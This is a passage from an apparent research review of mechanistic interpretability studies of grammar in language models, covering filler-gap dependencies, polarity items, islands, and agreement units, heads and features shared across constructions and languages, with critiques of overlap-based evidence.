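The heads might instead write several signals along different directions, only one of which is specific to fillers. Multiplying a head's whole output amplifies all of them. Boguraev and colleagues' agreement control uses sentences like "The boys that the man liked are", in which a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. Amplifying the heads helped with this kind of sentence, while the filler-gap directions affected it significantly less than they affected filler-gap sentences. This fits general heads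 that write specific signals, though the two results come from different models.

Amplifying only the filler-gap direction within each head's output would test this. If accuracy then rose only on filler-gap sentences, that direction would be a good candidate for the state behind the rule. Amplifying three other middle-layer heads would also be a useful control, since any change that makes the model rely more on earlier context might raise BLiMP accuracy a little.

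### Polarity items

The rule for "any" and "ever" looks like a harder case, because it depends on meaning as well as structure. Ladusaw proposed that these words need a downward-entailing context, which would unify the contexts that allow them, and experiments on people suggest that the connection is psychologically real. *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (2021) argued that an LSTM's internal activations reflect this property, and that the network therefore handles the licensing contexts uniformly.

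Kumon and Yanaka patched Pythia 1B in eight contexts that license negative polarity items and found that the important components varied. For negation, as in "No student", some of the important attention heads are in earlier layers, so the information reaches the last word sooner. The attention and perceptron blocks that matter most for conditionals differ from those that matter most for superlatives. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that each context needs its own mixture of syntactic and semantic information.

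The model appears to fail Evans's condition for Ladusaw's rule, but it might meet the condition for a grammar with several smaller rules. This is only a reason for doubt, because a search can find different components even when the mechanism is the same.

The eight contexts also differ in structure far more than the seven filler-gap constructions, which all fit one template with the filler just before "the man liked". Some of the variation may therefore come from the sentences themselves.

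Tang (2026), in *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any*, offers contrary evidence. Tang tested open models from four families, and 11 models passed an initial check that they handle negation and questions properly. For each layer, Tang averaged the activations just before the object in negations, questions and conditionals, which all license "any", and subtracted the average for contexts that do not license it. Removing the resulting direction weakened the effect of negation on "any" in all 11 models, by 21% to 76%, and by more than removing random directions did.

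A more informative test used three contexts that were not used to build the direction: "Only Tom bought anything", "Tom was the first to buy anything" and "Tom regretted having bought anything". Removing the direction also weakened licensing in these contexts, beyond the random baseline, in 8 of the 11 models. Negations, questions and conditionals either deny that Tom bought something or leave it open, but the three new contexts imply that he did, so the direction does not merely represent doubt about whether the event happened. The models also showed almost no licensing of "any" after "perhaps", which expresses doubt but does not license "any" in English. This pattern is consistent with a relaxed version of Ladusaw's rule.

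There are reasons for caution. In the three new contexts, the models license "any" on average only 25% to 54% as strongly as negation does, so there was little licensing to remove. Adding the corresponding direction from Mandarin sentences also made English "any" more likely in 9 models, which Tang takes as a sign that both directions contain something generic, such as negation. Finally, removing a direction tests for loss, and such tests are open to Davies's nutrient objection.

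Kumon and Yanaka's result and Tang's could both be right. Different heads might detect "no", "if" and "only" but write to a common direction, a possibility Kumon and Yanaka raised about filler-gap sentences. However, the important perceptron blocks also varied between contexts, and those blocks are among the components likely to read such a signal. Patching heads and removing the direction in the same model would show whether the same component reads the signal across licensing contexts.

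### Islands

Questions generally cannot take their gap from only one of two joined verb phrases, so "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong. Linguists call this kind of phrase a coordination island. But "I know what she looked down and saw" has the same surface structure and is fine.

*Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) uses ratings that Abigail Fergus and colleagues had collected from 442 people on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings vary by degrees, with averages of 6.29 for "looked down and saw", 5.24 for "drove to the market and bought", 2.76 for "cooked dinner and read" and 1.89 for "picked strawberries and wrote". Boguraev and Mahowald turned 33 of the items into embedded questions and measured how strongly each of 25 language models linked "what" to a gap, using a licensing score that rises when "what" makes a gap more expected and an ordinary object less expected.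 The correlation between this score and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across the models.

Boguraev and Mahowald then studied three small models, GPT-2, a Pythia model and Qwen2-0.5B. They trained directions on simple questions such as "I saw what she got" and applied them to sentences such as "I saw what she went back and got". The directions had more effect on the joined phrases where the model's licensing score was higher. They conclude that the models process these sentences with the ordinary filler-gap mechanism, and that something blocks it to varying degrees in islands.

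The correlation between the odds and licensing scores is evidence about which mechanism the model uses for the acceptable sentences, but not for the unacceptable ones. Apart from the base of the logarithm, the licensing score is the odds score of a perfect intervention, one that made the model behave exactly as if it had read "what" instead of "that". In GPT-2 it is 6.75 for "looked down and saw" and 0.37 for "picked strawberries and wrote", so no faithful intervention could have much effect on the strawberries sentence, whichever mechanism the model uses for it. If the acceptable sentences had their own mechanism, a direction from simple questions would have had little effect on them despite their high licensing scores. Dividing each odds score by its licensing score would show whether the direction accounts for the same share of the effect in every sentence.

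The model's left-to-right processing also suggests that the island blocks the filler's signal. The activations after "I know what she" are the same whether "looked down and saw" or "picked strawberries and wrote" follows. If they carry a filler that still needs a gap in the first sentence, they also carry it in the second, so whatever stops the model from expecting a gap must act later.

Boguraev and Mahowald looked for that later factor by training new directions to turn unacceptable sentences into acceptable ones. They used eight clearly good and eight clearly bad phrases, holding out two of each in every run. The positions of all 33 phrases along these directions followed the models' graded licensing scores, even for phrases not used in training. The relevant information was available from the first verb, although only GPT-2 showed strong effects that early.

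They also projected 100,000 short extracts from Project Gutenberg books onto one such direction in GPT-2, at the word "and". Phrases at the acceptable end, such as "crept up and stolen", use "and" to join stages of one event, while phrases at the other end, such as "books and papers", use it to join separate things. They propose that the model represents these two uses differently, but acknowledge that the direction might reflect something simpler, such as whether the first verb takes an object. That concern is reasonable, because a simple classifier using only the meanings of the words in the first verb phrase sorted all 16 extreme phrases correctly.

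Islands resemble Evans's case of a speaker who fails on *Fb* but still has the state for *F*. A state for the filler combines with a state for the kind of phrase that contains the gap, so a weak effect in "picked strawberries and wrote" does not show that the filler-gap state is missing or different. The graded ratings are a separate problem for Evans's condition, because there is no obvious point between 1.89 and 6.29 at which a sentence stops being an instance of the filler-gap rule.

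## Agreement units and heads shared across constructions and languages

Most filler-gap studies fit a direction on one construction and test it on another. Agreement studies have mostly identified the important units or attention heads in each construction or language separately and then measured their overlap, which makes it practical to compare dozens of languages.

### The thirty strongest neurons

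Mueller and colleagues made this comparison in 2022, when multilingual models that predict the next word were still rare. One of their models, XGLM, was of this kind. The other, multilingual BERT, fills in a blank and can use the words on both sides of it. They gave both models translations of the same sentence templates, which included three kinds of structure:

- simple agreement: "The athlete investigates"
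- agreement across a prepositional phrase: "The manager behind the bikes observes"
- agreement across a relative clause: "The farmers that the parent loves confuse"

For each structure in each language, they took the 30 neurons with the largest natural indirect effects on the choice of verb form.

Within English, the lists for different structures overlapped substantially in both models. Across languages, the overlap in XGLM was above chance for every pair of structures but far smaller than within one language. In multilingual BERT, it was mostly no higher than chance.

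The neurons that XGLM's languages shared don't seem to be specific to any one structure. English simple agreement shared no more neurons with French simple agreement than with French agreement where other words separate the subject from the verb. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these may be general syntax neurons. They also found almost no overlap between the agreement neurons and those for common word pairs ("police officer") or plausible descriptions ("red apple"), so the agreement neurons probably don't just respond to which words tend to go together.

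The results by layer are harder to reconcile with a single agreement rule. In every language tested, the strongest neurons have a different profile across the layers when the verb directly follows its subject than when other words come between them. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have one agreement mechanism whose result it uses differently depending on the words before the verb, or it may have two separate mechanisms. Their data don't settle which explanation is right. If the model has two mechanisms, it would fail Evans's condition for the agreement rule even within English.

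Thirty neurons are also a tiny part of the model. Mueller and colleagues changed neurons in growing groups, starting with the strongest. In XGLM, the effect on simple agreement peaked at 16.5% of the neurons for English (about 4,200) and 37.5% for Dutch (about 9,600). Two languages could therefore share thousands of useful neurons even if their top thirty differ.

Multilingual BERT shows another problem with looking only at the strongest neurons. Changing its strongest group of neurons had a very large effect on simple agreement, but changing all its neurons had almost none, because many of the others weakly favoured the wrong verb form.

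### Agreement among 67 English phenomena

Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared many more phenomena. Their search, which compares responses to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, gave them the top 1% of units for each of the 67 phenomena in BLiMP, in seven models with between 1.5 and 7.2 billion parameters. BLiMP sorts its phenomena into 12 categories, three of which concern agreement:

- determiner-noun agreement ("these dogs")
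- subject-verb agreement ("the dogs bark")
- anaphor agreement, where a word like "themselves" has to match the noun it refers back to

Units for one type of agreement overlapped with those for the other types by 15% to 23% on average, and with those for non-agreement phenomena by only 6% to 8%, compared with 1% expected by chance. In GPT-2 XL, where each set has 768 units, a 22% overlap is about 170 shared units. To check that the method doesn't just return units with extreme values, the researchers randomly labelled half of a set of grammatical sentences as ungrammatical and repeated the search. Sets from different halves of these data overlapped by only 1%.

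The three agreement categories also had the most internal overlap, with determiner-noun agreement highest at 69%. Part of that figure comes from near-duplicate tests. The two tests with the highest overlap in the benchmark, 86%, cover the same determiner-noun rule, one changing the noun and the other changing the determiner.

Zeroing each phenomenon's own units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the effect varied widely between models. Accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but by an average of 3.9 in the other five models, including only 0.8 in DeepSeek.

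The gap between selected and random units also depends on the procedure. In their appendices, Kryvosheieva and colleagues report that setting units to an average activation instead of zero lowered performance by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones. Zeroing 5% of units instead of 1% lowered it by 15.2 and 12.7 points, respectively. The selected units still seem to matter more than random ones, but by about two points in these versions, compared with six when 1% of units were zeroed.

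The larger gap in the evidence is that Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested each set of units only on the phenomenon they had used to find it. For example, they zeroed the units for subject-verb agreement and measured subject-verb agreement, but did not measure whether the model could still choose "themselves" over "himself". The 170 or so common units in GPT-2 XL might therefore contribute nothing to either phenomenon, and the other 600 in each set might cause the whole effect. The researchers acknowledge that they need further causal tests to show how important the common units are.

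A researcher could easily run the missing experiment by dividing the units for subject-verb agreement into those that also rank highly for anaphor agreement and those that don't, zeroing each group separately, and testing the model on both kinds of agreement and on an unrelated phenomenon. If the shared units support both kinds of agreement, zeroing them should hurt performance on both and leave performance on the unrelated phenomenon mostly unchanged.

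### Agreement or errors in general

Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured activations at the end of each sentence, so some of their units may respond to errors that have already appeared instead of helping the model choose a verb.

There is good evidence that language models carry a general signal that a sentence contains an error. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, studied 25 models and 40 of the BLiMP phenomena. For each phenomenon, they computed a direction as the difference between the average final-layer activations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then used that direction to classify sentences from the other phenomena, without further training.

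A direction learned from one phenomenon often worked on others. At the punctuation mark that ends the sentence, it succeeded on unrelated phenomena almost as often as on related ones, and excluding the related ones lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points. Accuracy was still higher within a phenomenon, by 6.6 points at the end of the sentence and by 14 points at the word where the error first appears. The signal therefore seems more specific at the error and more general at the end of the sentence, the position Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied.

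A general error signal would produce overlap between agreement and every other phenomenon, so it could explain the 6% to 8% overlap but not the additional overlap among types of agreement. The best remaining alternative to a common agreement mechanism is that agreement errors resemble one another in a narrower way, since they all involve a word in the wrong form in an otherwise normal sentence.

One of Kryvosheieva and colleagues' controls supports this worry. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentence grammatical. Then they searched for units that distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. That is lower than the overlap among types of agreement, as they stress, but it is well above the 6% to 8% overlap between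 agreement and other grammatical phenomena and close to the 15% for anaphor agreement. Some of the units that appear to link the types of agreement may therefore be sensitive to which word appears. Removing the units found in this control and measuring the overlap again would show how many.

Features that respond to errors also don't necessarily cause the model to avoid them. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) ablated internal features that respond strongly to ungrammatical sentences. This usually made those sentences more probable than ablating random features did, as expected if the features help the model reject errors. However, the effect was often about as large on grammatical sentences, and in GPT-2 only one of 13 phenomena met all the criteria for selectivity. Features that look like error detectors may therefore affect the probability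 of sentences in general.

Mueller and colleagues' method avoids this problem because both prompts are grammatical and stop before the verb. A neuron ranks highly only if it helps determine which verb comes next. Running that search on the three types of English agreement would better test whether they share a mechanism.

### Russian, Chinese and 57 languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their comparison in Russian and Chinese with Gemma, which supports both languages. The table shows how much the units for each type of agreement overlap with other units. The English figures are averages over all seven models, and the overlap expected by chance is 1% throughout.

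| Language and type of agreement | Same type | Other types of agreement | Other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, determiner-noun | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| English, subject-verb | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| English, anaphor | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |
| Russian, anaphor | 45.9% | 26.3% | 16.6% |
| Russian, noun phrase | 39.3% | 26.3% | 19.2% |
| Russian, floating quantifier | 25.1% | 24.3% | 17.1% |
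| Russian, subject-predicate | 21.4% | 22.3% | 15.6% |
| Chinese, anaphor number | 31.8% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Chinese, classifier-noun | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Chinese, anaphor gender | 8.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% |

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that different types of agreement draw on overlapping units in English, Russian and Chinese. The Russian figures support this, although agreement stands out less than in English because Russian phenomena overlap more in general. The Chinese figures don't, because different types of agreement share 0.5% to 2.5% of their units, about what chance would produce.

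That isn't necessarily a failure by the model, because classifiers and gender agreement in Chinese probably don't follow a single rule. A classifier is a word that comes between a number and a noun, a bit like "sheets" in "two sheets of paper", and the noun's meaning determines which one is correct. Gender agreement concerns the difference between "he" and "she", which Chinese makes only in writing. A model with separate mechanisms could therefore still meet Evans's condition for each. The benchmark calls both agreement, but linguists need not treat them as one rule.

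Units for Russian agreement overlapped with units for English agreement by 10%, about twice as much as with units for other English phenomena. The overlap between Chinese and English was 2.2%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues suspected that this difference reflects how similar the grammars are, so they extended the comparison to subject-verb agreement in 90 languages. The overlap ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Among the 57 languages with complete records of grammatical features, pairs with more similar grammars tended to share more units (rank correlation 0.46).

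The relationship is moderate, and grammar may not be what drives it. Serbo-Croatian and Czech are closely related, so they have many similar words as well as similar grammars. Comparing languages with similar grammar but little common vocabulary, such as Turkish and Tamil, would help separate the two factors. The tiny p-value also overstates the certainty, because the test treats 1,586 language pairs as independent observations although they come from only 57 languages. The search is also less reliable in some languages than in others. Two halves of the Russian data gave sets that overlapped by 66% on average, compared with 83% in English, so the maximum possible overlap is lower for some pairs than for others.

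### Attention heads in 29 languages

Attention heads are a natural place to look for agreement because the subject's number has to reach the position where the model predicts the verb. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, patched individual heads in six models from five families (BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen). Verbs change with the subject in 24 of their 29 languages, but not in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish. English is in between, because only the third person singular has its own form.

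Their prompts ask for a verb form, such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", with the same prompt in the other languages. They kept only verbs whose two forms differ in the last token. For example, some models split the Spanish "meto" (I put) and "metes" (you put) into "met" plus an ending, so the model has to predict "o" after "Yo met" and "es" after "Tú met". They then patched each head's output from one of the two prompts into the other.

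Gidi and colleagues' main score is the fraction of the gap between the two prompts' logit differences that a patch recovers. Suppose the logit of "es" is 4 higher than that of "o" on the "Tú" prompt and 2 lower on the "Yo" prompt. If patching one head into the "Yo" prompt raises the difference to 1, the head recovers (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or half. They repeated this for each head to map the whole model, then correlated the maps of different languages.

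Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation was 0.59. The average was positive for every contrast tested, ranging from 0.50 for changing "they" forms into "we" forms to 0.69 for changing "I" forms into "you" forms. Individual pairs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

The study also used a looser score so that it could include languages like Swedish, which have no second form to compare. This score measures how much the patch raises the logit of the correct form. On this score, the maps of two languages whose verbs agree with the subject resembled each other more than the maps of one language with agreement and one without. English behaved as if it belonged to both groups. In all six models, its map became more like those of the languages with agreement for contrasts that involve "he speaks".

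The English result is the most interesting because the language and the prompt stay the same and only the pronouns change, but noise may explain part of it. "I speak" and "you speak" have the same verb form, so swapping the subject should barely affect the prediction. The scores on the resulting map will mostly be small and noisy, and a noisy map won't correlate strongly with anything. This could also explain why Swedish and Chinese don't much resemble each other or the other languages. The low similarity in these cases therefore isn't good evidence of different mechanisms. The high similarity when the English verb does need an ending is still informative, since noise can't produce it.

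Another limitation is that Gidi and colleagues took the absolute values in the maps before comparing them, so a head that pushes toward the right form in Spanish and away from it in Finnish counts as evidence of similarity. They did this to compare where the important heads are instead of what they do.

Gidi and colleagues measured how each head divides its attention between the pronoun, the infinitive and the rest of the prompt. For heads that ranked in the top 20 for both of two languages, the profiles had an average similarity of 0.93. This is weak evidence that the shared heads do the same job, because a profile of three numbers that sum to 1 doesn't leave much room for difference. In languages with changing verbs, the important heads gave about 29% of their attention to the pronoun and 69% to the rest of the prompt, compared with 18% and 76% in the other languages. Gidi and colleagues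 describe this as a stark contrast, but the two average profiles still have a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

The prompt is also a problem because "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he" looks like text from a grammar book, and models have probably read many verb tables. The shared heads may fill in such tables instead of, or as well as, making verbs agree in ordinary sentences. The pronoun also comes right before the verb, so the prompt corresponds to simple agreement, which Mueller and colleagues found to have a different pattern from agreement over a distance. Gidi and colleagues chose the wording because it made the models most likely to give the correct form, and they acknowledge that the heads might not generalise to natural text.

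Ferrando and Costa-jussà provide some evidence from ordinary sentences. They searched English and Spanish separately in Gemma 2B and found the same head in layer 13. This evidence covers only one model and two related languages. Running Gidi and colleagues' 29-language comparison on sentences like "The keys to the cabinets" would be a much more convincing test.

Shared heads also might not be specific to agreement. *Focusing on Language* (2025) found some heads that contribute substantially to performance in every language it tested, though by different amounts. A search for important heads across languages could find these whatever the task. The best control would use the same prompt format for a different task, such as producing the verb's past tense, and check whether the same heads are important.

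Finally, heads are only part of the process. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the outputs of attention and of multilayer perceptrons separately, they found most of the agreement units in the perceptrons. Perhaps the heads carry information about the subject to the verb's position, where perceptrons help turn it into a verb form. If so, Gidi and colleagues' result concerns how that information is moved, and each language could still use it in its own way.

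### Features for number, gender and tense

Individual units are hard to study because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognise, such as plural nouns. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English text, and of Aya-23-8B, which was built to handle 23 languages.

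Brinkmann and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, for each grammatical property in each language, such as one that detects plural number in French sentences. They recorded the 32 features that most affected each probe's output. Up to 50% of the features for one property were the same across languages, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The overlap was about the same in both models, although Llama was trained on far less text in the other languages.

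Brinkmann and colleagues' percentage isn't comparable with Kryvosheieva and colleagues' because Brinkmann and colleagues divide the number of common features by the number that appear in either set, while Kryvosheieva and colleagues divide by the size of one set. If two sets of 32 have 16 features in common, the first method gives 16/48, or 33%, and the second gives 50%. An overlap of 50% by the first method means that about 21 of the 32 features are the same.

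Ablating all the features that ranked highly in at least two languages lowered the accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%, which is close to guessing. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%, so a small set of features accounts for most of what the probes detect. But the researchers trained the probes separately from the model, so the experiment shows only that the layer contains information about number in a form shared across languages. The model might choose its words by other means. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with large effects on a probe had much weaker effects on the text the model wrote.

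One study used a translation task in English, French, German and Turkish. For each property, such as past tense, the researchers picked one shared feature and forced it to a high or low value while the model translated a sentence. This often changed the property in the translation and rarely changed other properties. But for some properties, a single feature usually wasn't enough.

This experiment is stronger evidence than overlap because intervening on the same feature changes the model's output in several languages. But Brinkmann and colleagues chose features by inspecting them and had to adjust the intervention strength for particular properties and languages. They also often used values far outside the normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense. A change that large could work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

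Even at face value, the result concerns grammatical number, not the agreement rule. If forcing a plural feature makes the model write "were" in English and the equivalent in French, the model represents "plural" the same way in both languages, but each language could still have its own mechanism for matching verbs to subjects.

### What overlap can establish

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tested whether overlap between two tasks' circuits predicts that one task's circuit will work for the other. They found a circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of several tasks, then ran each circuit on the other tasks. They let the circuit work normally, replaced activations in the rest of the model with those from a prompt that calls for a different answer, and measured how much of the original performance remained.

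Over all pairs of tasks, overlap and this cross-task performance had a correlation of 0.86. Much of that correlation comes from the extremes, where circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed. Between these extremes, overlap predicts cross-task performance poorly. For example, the circuits for naming the country after "Tirana, the capital of" and for naming a category after "diamonds, and other" had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit achieved 61% of the capital circuit's performance on capitals, while the capital circuit achieved only 20% of the category circuit's performance on categories. Two versions of a number task had a similar overlap, 0.64, and both circuits worked well on both versions.

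Hanna and colleagues point out that performance depends on which components two circuits share, since some are much more important than others. Circuit overlap counts them all equally. It is also symmetric, so it can't show that one construction depends on another's mechanism but not the reverse, as seems to happen to some extent with topicalization and questions.

Running circuits on each other's tasks is a better test, but *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes that it favors components that help with the target task, so a circuit can score well partly because it leaves out components that normally work against the right answer.

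Most of the agreement results show intermediate overlap, which is the least informative kind. An overlap of 20% in units or a correlation of 0.59 between maps of heads is compatible with either one shared mechanism or two mechanisms that use some of the same units or heads. One unit can take part in several computations, and one head can write different signals along different directions.

Two constructions can share a mechanism even if a search finds different units or heads for each. A model can spread a signal over thousands of units, so a search that keeps only the top 30 or the top 1% will return somewhat different units each time, even if the signal is the same. Two different heads can also write to one direction that a later component reads. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' results for filler-gap phenomena may be an example. Units for different filler-gap phenomena in BLiMP overlapped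 by only 13%, compared with 5% for unrelated phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues argue from such figures that models lack general units for syntax, and they contrast this with Boguraev and colleagues' findings. The two results don't conflict, though. In Pythia, directions learned from some filler-gap constructions work in others, and the same three heads matter in all seven constructions. Counting the most responsive units could easily miss such a mechanism, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that looking only at single units may hide structure along other directions.

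Overlap is still useful for deciding where to look. Compared with both a chance level and a maximum from repeated searches, it can show that types of English agreement have more in common with each other than with unrelated phenomena, and that types of Chinese agreement probably don't form a single group. To show that English agreement has a common cause, a researcher would have to change the units found with sentences like "the dogs bark" and test whether the model's choice between "himself" and "themselves" changes too.

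## Subspaces that transfer between languages

In an early test of this kind, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found a direction for subject number in English sentences and used it to change the number of Spanish verbs. They also traced much of the path from the subject to the verb, and that path is stronger evidence of a common cause than the changed verbs are.

### One number signal for English and Spanish

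The test sentences put a relative clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The executives that embarrassed the manager have". In Gemma 2B, the subject's number reaches the last word mainly through head 7 of layer 13, which writes it along the direction used for steering.

The head's output feeds into neurons in the multilayer perceptrons of the same layer and later ones. The most important is neuron 2069 in layer 13. Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured how strongly the head drives this neuron by taking the dot product of the head's output and the neuron's input weights, which was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. A positive activation raises the scores of words like "are" and "were", while a negative one raises those of "is", "has" and "was". One neuron can do both because Gemma's design allows large negative activations. The neuron also favours the correct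 forms of the Spanish verbs in the test sentences, which mean "to be" and "to have".

So in this model the two languages share the same writer and at least one reader. The writer and reader are lasting parts of the network, which brings the result closer to Evans's condition than a shared direction alone would. However, the condition for the English or the Spanish rule does not require the languages to share anything.

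The components that read the subspace are only partly shared between languages. The perceptron in layer 17 contributes notably more in Spanish than in English, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà found neurons there that are specific to languages other than English. Neuron 2069 also pushes some less common verbs the wrong way. Among the words it raises when its activation is negative are the plural forms "continúan" in Spanish and "sembrano" in Italian.

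The pattern recurs in two related models, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, which each have one head with the same function, in layers 22 and 19 respectively. When Gemma 2 2B was steered with the English direction on Spanish sentences, it preferred singular verbs after plural subjects, but after singular subjects its preference for the correct singular verbs only weakened. Ferrando and Costa-jussà caution that other model families and more distant languages might behave differently.

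### Three phenomena in fifteen languages

Gidi and colleagues mapped attention heads in 29 languages but compared only the locations of the important heads. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues instead used DAS to learn a direction in one language and test it in others. They studied English, German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Galician, Romanian, Russian, Bulgarian, Farsi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

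| Phenomenon | English example | Choice of next word | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | The man / The men near the cabinet | is / are | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | James / Mary lied because | he / she | 13 |
| Filler-gap dependency | I know that / what she saw | the / full stop | 7 |

The second phenomenon is more a tendency than a rule. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues point out that "James lied because she told him to" is fine if "she" refers to someone mentioned earlier. The test still works because the models nearly always favour the matching pronoun.

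The researchers used four models. mGPT (1.3 billion parameters, 61 training languages) and Tiny Aya (3.4 billion parameters, more than 70 training languages) were built to be multilingual. The 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 were trained on general web text. For each language and phenomenon, the researchers learned a direction at every layer and at three positions in the sentence, then scored it on 100 new sentence pairs in each language.

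The experiment uses the three controls described earlier: arbitrary output words, a different phenomenon, and new grammatical output words such as "has" and "have". Transfer should be low with the first two and persist with the third.

Transfer between languages was significantly higher than in the first two controls at every position, for every phenomenon and in all four models. Comparison with the third control gives clearer evidence of transfer for number agreement than for filler-gap sentences. Transfer between languages written in different scripts also exceeded the controls, so shared pieces of words cannot account for all of the transfer.

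Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues expected more transfer within a language family, for example from English to Dutch, than across all languages. They found a significant advantage in only 13 of 36 comparisons: seven for number agreement, six for pronoun gender and none for filler-gap sentences. When they grouped languages by their patterns of transfer, Romance, Slavic and Germanic languages tended to fall near their relatives, but the groups were loose. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means every family forms its own tight cluster, most scores were within 0.3 of zero.

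The family advantage in number agreement looks even less secure with new output words. It was significant in seven of twelve comparisons with "is" and "are" and their equivalents, but in only two of twelve with "has" and "have". Related languages sometimes share an output word. The plural verb in the first test is "son" in both Spanish and Galician, so a direction that raised the score of "son" would work in both. Shared words may partly explain the drop, though results can also lose significance for less interesting reasons.

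### The same subspace with different contents

A direction can transfer between languages without carrying the same code in both. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) built an example in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*. They trained small transformers to add numbers in two invented languages with no words in common. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then wrap around, so 100 + 20 = 7. The training data included sums in both languages but no translations.

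Addition alone does not show which word in one language matches which word in the other. Doubling every number in one language turns 3 + 4 = 7 into 6 + 8 = 14, which is still correct. A model could therefore treat the word for 7 in one language like the word for 14 in the other and get every sum right. Riemenschneider and Frank show that 12,656 relabelings keep all the sums true, counting the one that changes nothing.

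The trained models stored their answers in the two languages in nearly the same subspace of eight directions. The overlap was 0.94, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.21 for random subspaces. The models also relied on this subspace, since removing the subspace found in one language while the model worked in the other lowered accuracy by 99 percentage points. Removing the subspace of a separately trained model lowered it by 0.1 points. But the contents of the subspace did not match between languages. The model's answer in one language, read off in the words of the other, was right 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing.

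This changed when models learned extra tasks. Subtraction singles out zero, because any number minus itself is zero, and models that learned subtraction aligned their representations of the two words for zero but not of the words for other numbers. Models that also learned to pick the larger of two numbers, a task consistent with only one labelling of the numbers, represented all the matching numbers in similar directions. Even in these models, reading an answer off in the other language worked only 12.5% of the time.

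Grammatical number has two values, so the only possible mix-up is swapping singular and plural. The fifteen-language study used only direction reuse, which cannot detect a swap. Steering Spanish verbs rules out a swap for English and Spanish in Gemma 2B, and the plural feature that Brinkmann and colleagues used to change translations suggests there is no swap in their four languages either. A swap also seems unlikely because, as Riemenschneider and Frank note, real training text has many more clues to translation, such as parallel passages and words common to both languages.

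### Distance between languages

Family membership is a crude measure of language similarity, so Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues also used *typological distance*. A public database, lang2vec, gives each language a vector of numbers describing its syntax, and the distance between two languages is small when their vectors point in similar directions.

They then fitted a regression at each position in the sentence. The quantity to predict was the highest odds score over all layers for each combination of model, training language and test language. The predictors were typological distance, model size and the interaction between them. These are the coefficients for distance:

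| Phenomenon | Earliest position | Middle position | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | −0.58 | −0.56 | −0.43 |
| Pronoun gender | −0.46 | −0.32 | −0.50 |
| Filler-gap dependency | −0.54 | −0.78 | −1.04 |

All nine coefficients are negative and highly significant, so directions work less well in more distant languages. Distance is measured in standard deviations. Since the odds score is a logarithm, a coefficient of −0.32 means that an intervention's effect on the relative odds shrinks by about 27% for each standard deviation of extra distance. The largest drop, about 65%, corresponds to a coefficient of −1.04. That coefficient is based on only five languages, because German and Dutch have no verb at the last position.

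Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues had also expected small models to share more between languages, because they have less room for separate mechanisms. Model size had no significant effect of its own, but at three of the nine positions, distance mattered slightly more in larger models.

Languages with similar syntax also tend to share more cognates and word pieces, and the study covers too few languages to separate the effects of syntax and shared vocabulary. Such a gradient could therefore reflect a shared grammatical state that fits some languages better than others, or a direction that depends partly on vocabulary.

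### Central languages as hubs

In the English filler-gap study, frequent constructions tended to be sources of transfer and rare ones recipients. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues looked for the same pattern among languages, expecting those with more training text to be the sources. They tested only mGPT, the one model in their study with public training data, and estimated the amount of text in each language from the number of web documents.

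They instead found that some languages were hubs. A language whose directions worked well in other languages also tended to respond well to directions from those languages. The table gives the correlations, where "hub score" is the average of a language's outgoing and incoming transfer and "centrality" is how close it is to the other languages in the sample.

| Correlation between | Number agreement | Pronoun gender | Filler-gap dependency |
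|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing and incoming transfer | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Hub score and centrality | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Hub score and amount of training text | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

In all three phenomena, hub status correlates more strongly with centrality than with the amount of training text. For pronoun gender, though, the correlation with training text is still sizable, at 0.72. The researchers call these results suggestive because each correlation is based on seven to thirteen languages.

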